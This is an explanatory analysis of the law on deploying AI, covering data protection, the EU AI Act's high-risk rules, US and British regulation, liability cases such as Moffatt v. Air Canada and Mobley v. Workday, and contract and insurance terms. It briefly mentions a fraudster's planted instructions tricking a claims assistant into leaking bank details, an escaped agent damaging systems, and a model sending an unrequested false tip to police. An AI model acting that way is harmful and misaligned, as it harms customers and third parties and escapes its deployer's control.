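The Royal Free, a British hospital trust in London, misjudged a use of this kind when it gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warned of kidney injury. The app used a fixed formula and no AI. In 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the law, partly because patients would not have expected the test. DeepMind was the processor, so the trust had to put things right.

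Training also makes the duty to delete much harder to fulfil. If a developer trains a model on an insurer's messages, it can delete one customer's messages from a log, but it may have to retrain the model to be sure of removing what the model learned from them. The insurer should therefore forbid training in the contract and list every other use it permits, with a time limit for each. It also has to consider how the model was built. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised in 2024 that an organisation deploying a model should make an appropriate check that the developer did not build it by processing personal data unlawfully.

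### The three compared

| | Banking | Cloud computing | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the main duty? | The bank | Each side for its own layers, with data and access always the customer's | The controller, though the processor has some duties of its own |
| What must the supplier provide? | Under DORA, access for inspections and a workable exit | What the contract promises, usually reports from outside auditors | Security, breach warnings, help with people's requests and proof of compliance |
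| Can the customer verify it? | It has the right to, but most British firms rely on vendors' assurances for AI | It can check its own settings, but seldom the provider's | It has a right to audit, but large suppliers often offer a report instead |
| Does anyone supervise the supplier? | Financial regulators, if the supplier is designated as critical | Cybersecurity regulators in Britain and the EU | The data protection regulator, which can fine a processor directly |

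Data protection gives the insurer the broadest rights, because they apply to every processor, however small, and don't depend on the insurer's bargaining power. But they cover only the handling of personal data, so a vendor could meet all these duties and still sell an assistant that misreads flood claims.

Model risk management comes closest to what the insurer needs, because it requires evidence that a product works for the customer's own purpose. The American agencies have excluded generative AI from it, and most of the British firms surveyed have trouble applying it to products they didn't build.

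## What do AI laws require of developers and deployers?

The EU AI Act, unlike data protection law, requires evidence that a system is accurate and safe, but mostly for uses on a fixed list. The list includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling motor claims. An insurer that uses AI for both therefore has many duties under the Act for its pricing model and very few for its claims assistant.

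The Act can also apply to a British insurer. Article 2 covers deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU, for example when the assistant answers a customer in Ireland.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text article by article.

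### Which systems are high-risk?

Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is a safety part of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and the law already requires an outside body to check that product. The second is if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring people's credit, or assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance.

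The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the Annex III list as exhaustive. The law firm William Fry reads the draft as leaving out systems that insurers use solely to manage claims. The motor claims assistant therefore falls outside the list both because it handles claims and because motor insurance is neither life nor health insurance. Coverage within life and health insurance is less settled. In *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a summary of European actuaries' response to the draft, Hadjistyllis expects the guidelines to decide whether life and health pricing models are covered.

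A system's risk class depends on the purpose its provider states for it. Under the Act, that includes what the provider says in the instructions, technical documents and sales material, so a provider can't advertise a product for pricing health insurance and then deny that it is high-risk. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the high-risk list either.

A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. Software that copies life insurance applications into a standard form might qualify, but a model that predicts each applicant's health could not, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

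An organisation can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. Suppose the claims assistant summarises a customer's injuries, and a second program uses the summary to set that customer's health premium. Under the draft guidelines, the two count as one high-risk system if together they materially influence the decision. The same applies to agents that work together.

### What must model developers pass on?

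Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The information must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the form and maximum size of its inputs, and the kind of data used to train it.

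Annex XII doesn't list test results, so a vendor may have to negotiate with the developer to get them. The developer has to record them in a fuller file, which the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request.

The duty is also owed only to the application builder. An insurer that builds its own assistant on the model is entitled to the information, but one that buys the finished assistant isn't. If the product were high-risk, the vendor would have to use the instructions for use to give its customer the information it needs. That requirement doesn't apply to a motor claims assistant, so the insurer depends on its contract and its rights under DORA and the GDPR.

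Developers that publish a model under an open licence, along with its weights and architecture, don't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers that must prepare the documents can withhold trade secrets from the builders. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

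### Providers and deployers of high-risk systems

If the insurer also sells life insurance and buys a model that sets premiums, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system and the insurer is its deployer. Most duties of one party correspond to a duty of the other.

| Subject | Vendor, as provider | Insurer, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | State the purpose, the tested accuracy and the known risks | Use the model as the instructions describe |
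| Human oversight | Design the model so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
| Data | Train and test on relevant, representative data | Check that the input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Monitoring | Collect experience from customers, and correct or withdraw a faulty model | Watch the model in use, report problems and suspend it if it may pose a risk |
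| Logs | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Before use | Assess the model against the Act's requirements, register it and apply the CE mark | Assess its effect on people's fundamental rights |

Article 9 requires the vendor to test the system against measures and probability thresholds that the vendor set beforehand, which is similar to the practice Singapore recommends in its voluntary guidelines. Article 13 requires the vendor to tell the insurer the level of accuracy found in testing and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy.

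Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, including one on input data. That duty matters if the vendor trained the model mainly on applicants aged 25 to 60 and the insurer wants to use it for 75-year-olds. The vendor can't know who will apply, so the insurer has to notice the mismatch.

If the insurer has reason to think that the model may pose a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the vendor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend the model. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a model that unlawfully overcharged disabled applicants could cause one without injuring anyone.

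The oversight duty is hard to fulfil. Article 14 requires vendors to enable overseers to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, but wrong advice misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial despite their training. An insurer that appoints a trained overseer may comply with Article 26 and still miss many of the model's mistakes, unless it measures how many the overseer catches.

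The insurer must also tell life insurance applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Insurers and other financial firms that follow the EU's financial rules on internal governance automatically meet the monitoring duty, which spares them some duplicate work.

### The impact assessment

Only some deployers have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. Article 27 covers public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to score people's credit or to price life or health insurance. The insurer must therefore assess its pricing model but not its claims assistant. The assessment must describe six things, shown here with invented answers.

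| Required description | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| How the insurer will use the model | It proposes a premium for each life insurance applicant |
| For how long and how often | For three years, on about 40,000 applications a year |
| Who is likely to be affected | Applicants, especially those with long-term illnesses, and their families |
| What could harm them | The model overestimates the risk of a rare illness, so cover becomes unaffordable |
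| How people will oversee it | An underwriter reviews every premium more than 50% above the standard rate |
| What happens if the harm occurs | The insurer suspends the model, recalculates premiums and hears complaints |

The insurer must complete the assessment before it first uses the model, send the result to the supervising authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment or one by the vendor. Since the 2026 amendment, it can also refer to or include parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same answers.

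Article 27 doesn't set a minimum standard for the answers, so the insurer could write in the fifth that its underwriters will catch wrong premiums without testing whether they do. To make that answer useful, the insurer could include 100 deliberately wrong premiums in a trial and report how many the underwriters corrected.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

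| What the insurer does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Gives the motor claims assistant its own brand name | The assistant remains outside the high-risk list |
| Uses the assistant for home insurance claims as well | The assistant remains outside the list |
| Uses the assistant to set health insurance premiums | The insurer becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
| Puts its own name on the life insurance pricing model | The insurer becomes the provider, though its contract can assign the duties differently |
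| Retrains the pricing model in a way the vendor hadn't planned | The insurer becomes the provider if the change affects compliance with the Act |
| Adds a tool that judges from callers' voices whether they are lying | The tool is probably high-risk, because the Act lists systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data |

The insurer can avoid some of these surprises, because a change isn't a "substantial modification" if the vendor planned for it in the original assessment. An insurer that wants to retrain the pricing model on its own customers' data each year should ask the vendor to cover this in that assessment and to set limits on how much the model's results may change.

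Once the insurer becomes the provider, the vendor stops being the provider of that system but still has to help. The 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing.

But the vendor owes none of this if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A vendor of motor claims software has good reason to say so in every contract. An insurer that ignored this term and used the assistant for health premiums would have all the provider's duties but no right under this rule to the vendor's documents. Another part of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and access the provider needs. It is unclear how much that would help an insurer whose supplier had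 forbidden the use.

### When do the duties begin?

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans on harmful uses, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people about AI, and the Commission's power to fine model developers |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including life and health insurance pricing |
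| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The amendment delayed the Annex III duties by 16 months, mainly because the technical standards that would help providers comply were late. Providers that follow such a standard are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

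Under Article 111, a high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. If the insurer starts using its pricing model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it could use the model for years without having to meet the high-risk duties. High-risk systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

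Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of text and image generators that were on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to make sure software can recognise the output as AI-generated.

For the claims assistant, most of the duties in force fall on the vendor. Under Article 50, the vendor must design the assistant so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The deployer's duties in the same article concern deepfakes, published text on matters of public interest, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. The insurer therefore has little more than a duty to support its staff's understanding of AI. The amendment softened this duty because the original Act required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, which the European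 Union concluded was a burden on smaller firms in particular.

### The United States

The United States has no general law on deploying AI. Colorado came closest in 2024, when it passed what Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes as the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI. It would have required deployers to run risk-management programmes. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), critics objected that the law was too broad, burdensome for businesses and unclear. The state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect.

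The replacement is narrower. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It applies to deployers and developers, including companies that build decision tools, such as the insurer's vendor. Developers must give deployers technical documentation. If a decision goes against a consumer, the deployer must explain it and offer a meaningful human review on request, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq.

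Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) reports that such adverse outcomes include a materially worse price. An automated life insurance premium would therefore fit the definition more easily than a storm claim paid a week late. Developers and deployers share liability for unlawful discrimination according to their relative fault. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the law voids contract terms that would shield either from liability for its own violations.

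The Colorado law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. xAI, an AI developer, is challenging the law in court, and LawFuel reported in June that the court had suspended enforcement. According to its report, xAI will make a request to the court within 28 days of the state finishing its detailed rules, and the suspension will last until 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the state finished the rules on 31 December, xAI used all 28 days and the court ruled immediately, enforcement could begin on 11 February 2027.

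Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in decisions such as hiring or promotion if the effect is to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI in these decisions. The law would apply to the insurer when it recruits claims handlers in Chicago, but not when it settles claims. These rules place no duty on the model developer, so an employer that wants to know whether the model favours some groups has to test it or obtain the evidence by contract. New York City has a separate law on audits of hiring software.

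In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the systems, although their chief AI officers could grant waivers. The rules apply directly to agencies as deployers, and to developers and vendors only through purchasing contracts. If a federal agency used the claims assistant to decide flood insurance claims, it would probably have to meet these requirements, while a private insurer using the same software would not.

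The main AI bills before Congress focus on developers of the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Set up evaluations by independent organisations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
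| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Place government evaluators inside AI companies and set safety standards that models must meet |

All three proposals would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None would require the insurer to test its claims assistant. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, explicitly did not apply after deployment, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

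The SAFE AI Act would also cover a developer's internal use of a model, so it would apply to AI companies when they are deployers themselves. It could still affect other deployers, for example if the government ordered a developer to halt the model behind the claims assistant.

### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

Britain has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. In 2023 the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and ways to challenge decisions. It did not turn the principles into law, so the binding duties come from other rules, most of which apply whether or not AI is involved.

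For the claims assistant, this approach protects the customer more than the EU's high-risk list does. The FCA requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. An insurer that refuses a valid storm claim breaks that rule whether a clerk or a language model made the mistake. Data protection law gives people further rights over significant automated decisions, including the right to ask for a person to intervene.

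The FCA's claims rules bind the insurer, not the model developer, and they don't list the test results that a vendor must hand over. The insurer has to translate a duty to act fairly into error limits, logs and contract terms. An insurer with experienced staff can do this, and may prefer the freedom. A small online shop has no specialist regulator to ask, and has to work out from consumer, equality and data protection law what its chatbot may do.

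Britain's system also depends on how well each regulator covers its field. For example, some AI scribes fall outside the rules for medical devices. The EU's fixed list leaves similar gaps, but readers can find them in one document.

| Rules | Do they bind developers? | Do they bind deployers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, mostly for high-risk uses |
| Colorado's new law | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois's employment law | No | Yes, if they are employers |
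| US federal agency rules | Only through contracts | Yes, if they are federal agencies |
| Three bills in Congress | Yes, for the most capable models | No, apart from some developers' own use |
| Britain's existing rules | Only where a general law or a regulator's powers cover them | Yes |

### Objections to rules based on roles

Critics of these laws worry that organisations will complete the paperwork without making their systems safer. The impact assessment allows this, since the insurer can describe a risk and an overseer and submit the form without finding out whether the oversight works. As defenders of the laws usually reply, a written record makes someone think about the harm and gives regulators something to check, but it is much more useful if it includes measurements. Article 9 of the Act requires measurements from providers, and the Act could reasonably have required them from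 deployers too.

Colorado instead replaces much of the advance paperwork with rights for individuals, including the right to request a review of a decision. A review can correct a mistake, which a form may not, but it helps only people who ask for one. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants and 5% of them request a review. Even if every review succeeds, 950 people remain wrongly refused, and the deployer may never learn about them. Reviews are therefore useful alongside monitoring but are a poor replacement for it.

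Another objection is that the law gives deployers duties they can't fulfil without a developer's help, an argument Punzi and colleagues made about recruitment software. Defenders of the Act can point to the instructions for use, the developer's duty to inform builders, and the written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. Together these should help the insurer with its life insurance pricing model. They help much less if the developer released the model under an open licence, the vendor forbade high-risk uses, or the product isn't high-risk.

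Role-based rules can also discourage useful changes. An insurer that finds its pricing model unfair to older applicants might hesitate to retrain it, because retraining could make the insurer the provider. Without this rule, however, a deployer could alter a tested model beyond recognition and nobody would have to test it again. Vendors can avoid most of the problem by planning for likely corrections in their original assessment, but if a fault is one that nobody foresaw, the insurer must still either wait for the vendor or take on the provider's work.

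The fixed list is a crude measure of harm. A wrongly refused claim after a house fire could hurt a family more than a slightly high life insurance premium, yet the high-risk rules cover only the premium. But the list makes the law predictable, and it means that thousands of harmless systems don't need the paperwork. The Commission must consider each year whether the list needs changing. Article 7 allows it to add uses within the eight existing areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Access to essential private services is one of those areas, so the Commission could arguably add home insurance claims without a new Act.

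## Who pays when a deployed system causes harm?

A fine doesn't compensate a customer whose storm claim the assistant wrongly refused, because the money goes to the state. In Britain the customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order an insurer to pay. People who go to court instead usually bring one of four kinds of legal claim.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Where opaque AI makes this hard |
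|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other side broke a promise and this caused a loss | A promise of "reasonable care" is hard to test against an AI system |
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, was careless, and caused a loss that the law compensates | The claimant may not know which company's part failed or what tests it ran |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the damage, whether or not anyone was careless | One bad answer may not show that the software is defective |
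| Employer's or principal's liability | An employee did wrong in the course of the job, or a legal agent did wrong while acting for the defendant | Software isn't a person, so it can't commit the wrong that someone else must answer for |

A legal agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, called the principal.

The policyholder's easiest option is to claim under the contract. That claim depends on whether the policy covers storm damage to fences, so the policyholder needs no evidence about how the assistant reached its answer.

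Negligence is harder to prove. Suppose someone uses a forged invoice to trick the assistant into revealing a customer's bank details. To win against the vendor, the customer has to show what a careful vendor would have done and that it would have prevented the leak, but the evidence is in the logs and test reports of three companies. Reed and colleagues add that people aren't legally liable for every failure of a machine or legal agent. Liability depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took. If nobody could have foreseen what an AI system did, the victim may be unable to hold anyone liable for the loss.

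### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. The airline refused the application, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

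Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small claims body in British Columbia. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to prove that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it was careless in making the statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that Moffatt lost money as a result.

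Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. The tribunal ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

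Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's false statement, so he didn't need to know how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada didn't explain. But the tribunal found the airline careless without examining how it had tested the chatbot, and a court might want more evidence. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem superficially. Business Law Today also notes that the ruling isn't a court decision.

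The insurer should still expect the same argument. If its assistant tells a customer that the policy covers a hire car for 14 days and the customer hires one, the facts are close to Moffatt's. A warning that "the assistant can make mistakes" might make the customer's reliance less reasonable, but the tribunal didn't have to consider such a warning.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to handle applications. By his account, all of them rejected him, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

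His surviving federal claims allege "disparate impact", meaning that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group, even if nobody intended it. The laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was neither.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let these claims continue. She accepted that employers had plausibly delegated part of their traditional role to Workday, because its tools allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. It made no difference that software did this work instead of a person.

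Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects every applicant who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it don't know it does this. The employers haven't discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor can't be liable either, it seems nobody would be liable.

A legal agent must normally be subject to the principal's control, a requirement that is hard to apply to software when employers can't see how it ranks people. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can switch off a feature, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. This argument is plausible, but it also means that employers can't easily blame the supplier for what they chose not to check.

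Mobley still has to prove that the tools had the effect he alleges. If a tool advanced 300 of every 1,000 applicants under 40 and 200 of every 1,000 over 40, anyone with the applicants' ages and results could see the gap. But the employers hold the applicants' records, and the supplier holds the results of its own tests.

In May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its bias-test data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice, so it was confidential. The court also found that Workday didn't control its customers' applicant data, although some customers had told the claimants to ask Workday for it.

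Workday has lost other rulings. In June, Lin let claims under Californian law proceed and held that a supplier can be directly liable for its own part in hiring (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July, the court refused Workday an early appeal on whether federal age-discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate impact claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that it doesn't, as Workday pointed out in January, according to HR Dive.

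The next dispute is over which applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a nationwide group to bring the age claim, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday says that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, and that each employer configures the features and makes its own decisions. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that hadn't switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

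Lin's reasoning depends on the wording of employment laws, so it wouldn't make the insurer's vendor liable to a policyholder. But it shows that a supplier can't count on avoiding a lawsuit just because someone else made the final decision.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved that date forward from 9 December. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

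Only individuals can claim, and only for losses from injury, damage to property or the loss of personal data files. Damage to property used solely for work isn't covered.

| What happens to an Irish customer or the insurer | Can anyone claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The assistant says it is safe to switch on the power in a flooded kitchen, and the customer gets an electric shock | Possibly |
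| The assistant wrongly refuses a £3,000 claim | No, because the loss is only financial |
| The assistant pays £500 to a fraudster | No, because the insurer is a company and has lost only money |

The first answer is uncertain because the directive's preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product. A vendor might argue that the assistant's advice was information, and the customer would reply that the software was unsafe because it produced that advice.

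If the customer is right, the vendor is liable as the manufacturer. The model developer is also liable if the vendor approved building the model into the product and a defect in the model made the product defective. The insurer can become liable if it substantially modifies the product outside the vendor's control, or if it puts its own name on the product and presents itself as the manufacturer.

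The customer can recover the full amount from any one of the liable companies, which can then seek contributions from the others. No company can use a contract term to limit what it owes the customer, or pay less because a fraudster's planted instructions helped cause the injury. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence would be hard to use for a weakness as well known as prompt injection.

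The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove claims about opaque systems. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the defendant fails to do so. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement designed to prevent the harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a claim is still excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

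A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people prove fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims over a wrongly refused insurance policy or an unfair job rejection therefore still depend mostly on each country's own rules of proof.

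Incidents with AI agents have revived the argument. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, was interviewed for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Uuk said that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies' experiments cause harm, and named Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has maintained that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. But the Act mainly sets duties and fines, and a business whose systems are damaged by an escaped agent needs compensation.

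Britain still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and it is doubtful whether that covers software supplied without a physical product.

### Who answers for an agent's actions?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a draft statement in January 2026 on how the private law of England and Wales applies to harm from AI. Its starting point is that an AI system isn't a legal person, so responsibility has to rest with the people and companies around it. The taskforce's statements don't bind courts, though judges have relied on an earlier one about cryptoassets.

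Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition regulator, told a conference on 25 September that agents are tools, according to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026). He said that when companies had described systems as acting beyond human control, the records later showed that the systems were carrying out someone's instructions. His remarks created no rule. Reuters took them to be about developers, but Hennis argues that the same logic applies to deployers, whose staff instruct agents and give them access to the organisation's systems.

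Holding whoever gave the instruction responsible works well when an insurer tells its assistant to settle claims without checking the invoices. It works badly for prompt injection, where the instruction comes from a fraudster nobody can find. It also applies only loosely to the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because nobody had told Anthropic's model to contact them.

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under Ferguson's account, developers would rarely bear that liability. If the assistant sent a customer's file to a stranger, the draft might give the customer a claim against the developer, even though neither the customer nor the insurer had a contract with that developer.

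### How contracts move the loss

Companies can use four kinds of contract term to move losses among themselves. Usage rules define what the customer may do with the product, and disclaimers list what the supplier doesn't promise. A liability cap limits how much the supplier will pay, and an indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a particular kind of claim.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms in late 2025 were similar.

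| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules on insurance | A qualified person must review certain high-risk decisions about individuals, including on claims, before they become final | Customers must not automate high-stakes insurance decisions without human review |
| Accuracy | No promise that outputs are accurate | No promise that outputs are accurate |
| Liability cap | Generally the fees paid in the previous 12 months | Generally the fees paid in the previous 12 months |
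| Indemnity for customers | Covers certain copyright and similar claims | Covers certain copyright and similar claims |

Both companies also required customers to cover certain claims that arose from breaking the rules. The first row is a problem for the invented insurer, because an assistant that refuses claims or pays up to £500 without anyone's approval may break either company's rules. The developer's customer is the vendor, which will probably pass the restriction on to the insurer. Before launch, the insurer should ask the vendor which usage rules apply and get written confirmation that they permit this use.

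Neither indemnity would help with a wrongly paid claim. Suppose the vendor carelessly turns off a filter, and the insurer pays £500 on each of five forged invoices a day for 120 days, losing £300,000. If the insurer pays the vendor £100,000 a year and the contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, it can recover at most £100,000 from the vendor, even if it proves that the vendor broke the contract. It can also pursue the fraudsters, if it can find them.

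If the assistant wrongly refuses a claim for a £3,000 repair, the insurer can't pass the £3,000 on to the vendor, because the insurer already owed it under the policy. It may be able to recover the extra costs of the mistake, such as interest, compensation for the delay and staff time spent on the complaint. Many vendors exclude indirect losses, so the parties could end up arguing over each of these items.

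Before it signs, the insurer might ask for a liability cap of three years' fees for security failures, which would cover the whole £300,000 in the example. It should also ask for a promise it can measure. Suppose the vendor promises no more than one misstatement of cover in 1,000 replies, and staff find 18 in a random sample of 6,000. If the true rate were at the promised limit, the chance of finding 18 or more would be less than one in 10,000. The insurer could use this result to show that the vendor broke its promise, which would be much more convincing than arguing over whether the vendor took reasonable care.

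English law sets some limits on these terms. A business can't exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. A court can also generally refuse to enforce unreasonable standard terms that limit a business's liability to another business. A vendor that refused to negotiate its standard terms is more exposed to that challenge than one that offered a higher liability cap for a higher price.

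### Insurance against AI failures

The insurer can itself buy insurance for losses that its suppliers won't cover. Its existing policies against professional mistakes, cyberattacks and fraud may cover an AI failure even if they don't mention AI, but some American insurers have begun to remove this cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI in several kinds of liability policy. A deployer should therefore reread its policies at each renewal.

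Other companies sell policies designed for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began working with Lloyd's of London underwriters to offer cover for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot that was right 95% of the time at first and later only 85%. A chatbot that had always been right 85% of the time would not qualify, so the buyer needs a reliable test result from the start to show that performance has fallen.

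The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, ties insurance to testing more directly. It publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers issues such as security, data leaks and unreliable answers. To be certified, companies must have their controls audited and their agents tested, and insurers can use the results to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. An organisation that helps insure what it certifies has a reason to find faults, because it may share the cost of any it misses, but it also has a reason to keep the tests easy enough to attract customers, especially while it is small.

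A certificate for the vendor's agent wouldn't by itself insure the claims department. The insurer would need to check whether the policy covers deployers, whether it reimburses money sent to fraudsters, and whether it still applies after the vendor changes the model.

### Do liability and insurance make firms safer?

The argument for liability is that companies take more care when they pay for the harm they cause. Suppose the vendor's system has a 10% chance each year of a fault that costs the insurer £1 million, and £30,000 of testing would halve that chance. The testing saves an average of £50,000 a year, so it is worthwhile for whoever bears the loss. If a contract caps the vendor's liability at £100,000, the testing saves the vendor an average of only £5,000 a year, so the vendor has no financial reason to pay for it. The insurer could pay for the tests itself if the vendor gives it enough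 access.

Insurance could restore some of the incentive if insurers charge careful firms less or refuse to cover careless ones. It could also weaken the incentive, because a firm with cover has less to lose.

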